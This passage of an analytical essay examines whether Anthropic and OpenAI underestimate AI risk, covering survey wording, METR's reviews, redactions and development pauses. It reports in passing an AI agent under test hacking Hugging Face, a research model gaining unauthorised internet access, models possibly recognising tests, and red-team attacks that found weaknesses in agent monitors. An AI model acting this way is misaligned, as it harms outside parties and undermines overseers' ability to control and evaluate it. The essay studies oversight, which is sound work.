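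Anthropic also lists four main limitations of its August misalignment assessment, each of which would mean it had underestimated the danger. For example, models might recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes. A team that needed to avoid bad news would be unlikely to draw up such a list. However, Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

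In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. It based the decision on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its July policy already covered expected doublings, so it could arguably have reached this conclusion in August, when its best estimate was just below two. It is unclear whether METR's work, new data or the filing itself prompted the change. Companies can be sued for hiding known risks from investors, so they have a stronger legal reason to mention a danger in a securities filing than in a risk report.

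OpenAI has gone further and interrupted its own work several times:

- X-Risk Daily (2026) reported that the company announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra, after internal tests found that it had made significant progress in autonomous coding and cybersecurity.
- X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. An AI agent that it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face, the month before.
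- In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.
- In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

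These expensive decisions are better evidence of sincere concern than a sentence in a report. OpenAI paused Astra's development and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, so its internal estimates were high enough to stop work. But the slowdown on 18 August and the pause in September followed incidents that OpenAI had failed to prevent. It would presumably have contained its agent better if it had expected an attack on another company, so its earlier estimate of that danger was probably too low. NASA similarly made the shuttle safer mainly after accidents.

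Anthropic has also slowed some of its work. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety.

### Where the reassurance came from

The morale argument implies that staff will give low risk estimates when asked, but Anthropic's staff did not. Nearly a third of February survey respondents initially gave worrying answers, and staff in the October polls reported enormous gains. The reassurance seems to have come from how the company wrote the questionnaire, chose whom to follow up with and summarized the answers.

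Flawed survey design best explains the February case, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted a particular result. A team that checks every new model against the same threshold, and has always found that its models fall short, could easily write "we don't expect to see" without thinking about how it would affect the answers. Still, the writers expected a reassuring result, perhaps partly because they wanted one, and METR's review cannot show whether that was so.

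Anthropic also had an incentive to avoid crossing the threshold, because its own rules would have required a more comprehensive risk report if it had become less confident that Opus 4.6 fell short. That is a modest burden for such a large company, and probably too small to explain much in February. By August, Anthropic had more reason to care about its public wording. The gap between its public and private versions could be strategic misrepresentation, but it was small, and Anthropic showed the private version to the people most likely to notice the gap.

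Anthropic could easily measure the effect of its wording by giving a random half of its staff the February questionnaire and the other half a neutral one, using the same finer answer scale for both and following up with everyone or no one. To reliably detect an increase in the share of worried staff from 10% to 30%, it would need about 60 people in each group, far more than the 16 it asked. A difference between the groups would show that the wording had biased the answers. If both groups gave the same answers, the wording would not be the cause, and morale or selection would become more plausible causes of any remaining bias.

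### What outside reviewers are free to publish

Anthropic had some control over what METR published, and its terms have changed over time.

| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 review | The report, the survey questions and other unpublished material | It could redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither |
| October 2026 review of the misalignment section | Only the internal version of the August report | It could redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither |
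| November 2026 assessment | Internal data and interviews with staff | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A lab's power to veto a review can bias the record even if the lab never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. METR was also allowed to say publicly that the May review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it had never appeared.

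An earlier draft of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version listed 9 and 3. After private discussions, Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before it published its report. These fixes are a good reason to have reviewers, but because of them, comparing the final documents understates how far the company's first draft leaned towards reassurance.

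In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic requires the evaluators to hold no shares in the company. METR took no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it still depends on the company for data, and a reviewer who is too harsh might not get access again.

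The November redactions limit what outsiders can check. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential information that could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". If the strongest evidence of acceleration is confidential, outsiders will also tend to underestimate how fast AI is progressing, and therefore the danger, even if nobody inside the company is biased.

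METR has tested some of the safeguards on which these verdicts depend. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents, and another worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to attack OpenAI's. Both efforts found new weaknesses. The companies therefore did not know about every weakness in their safeguards, but this doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because skilled attackers usually find something.

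Nearly all of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published its risk verdicts and let outsiders criticize them. Companies that do neither may be more biased or just more private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but it gives METR's own assessment of the danger. Reviewers would also need to see those companies' internal estimates to learn whether they are too low.
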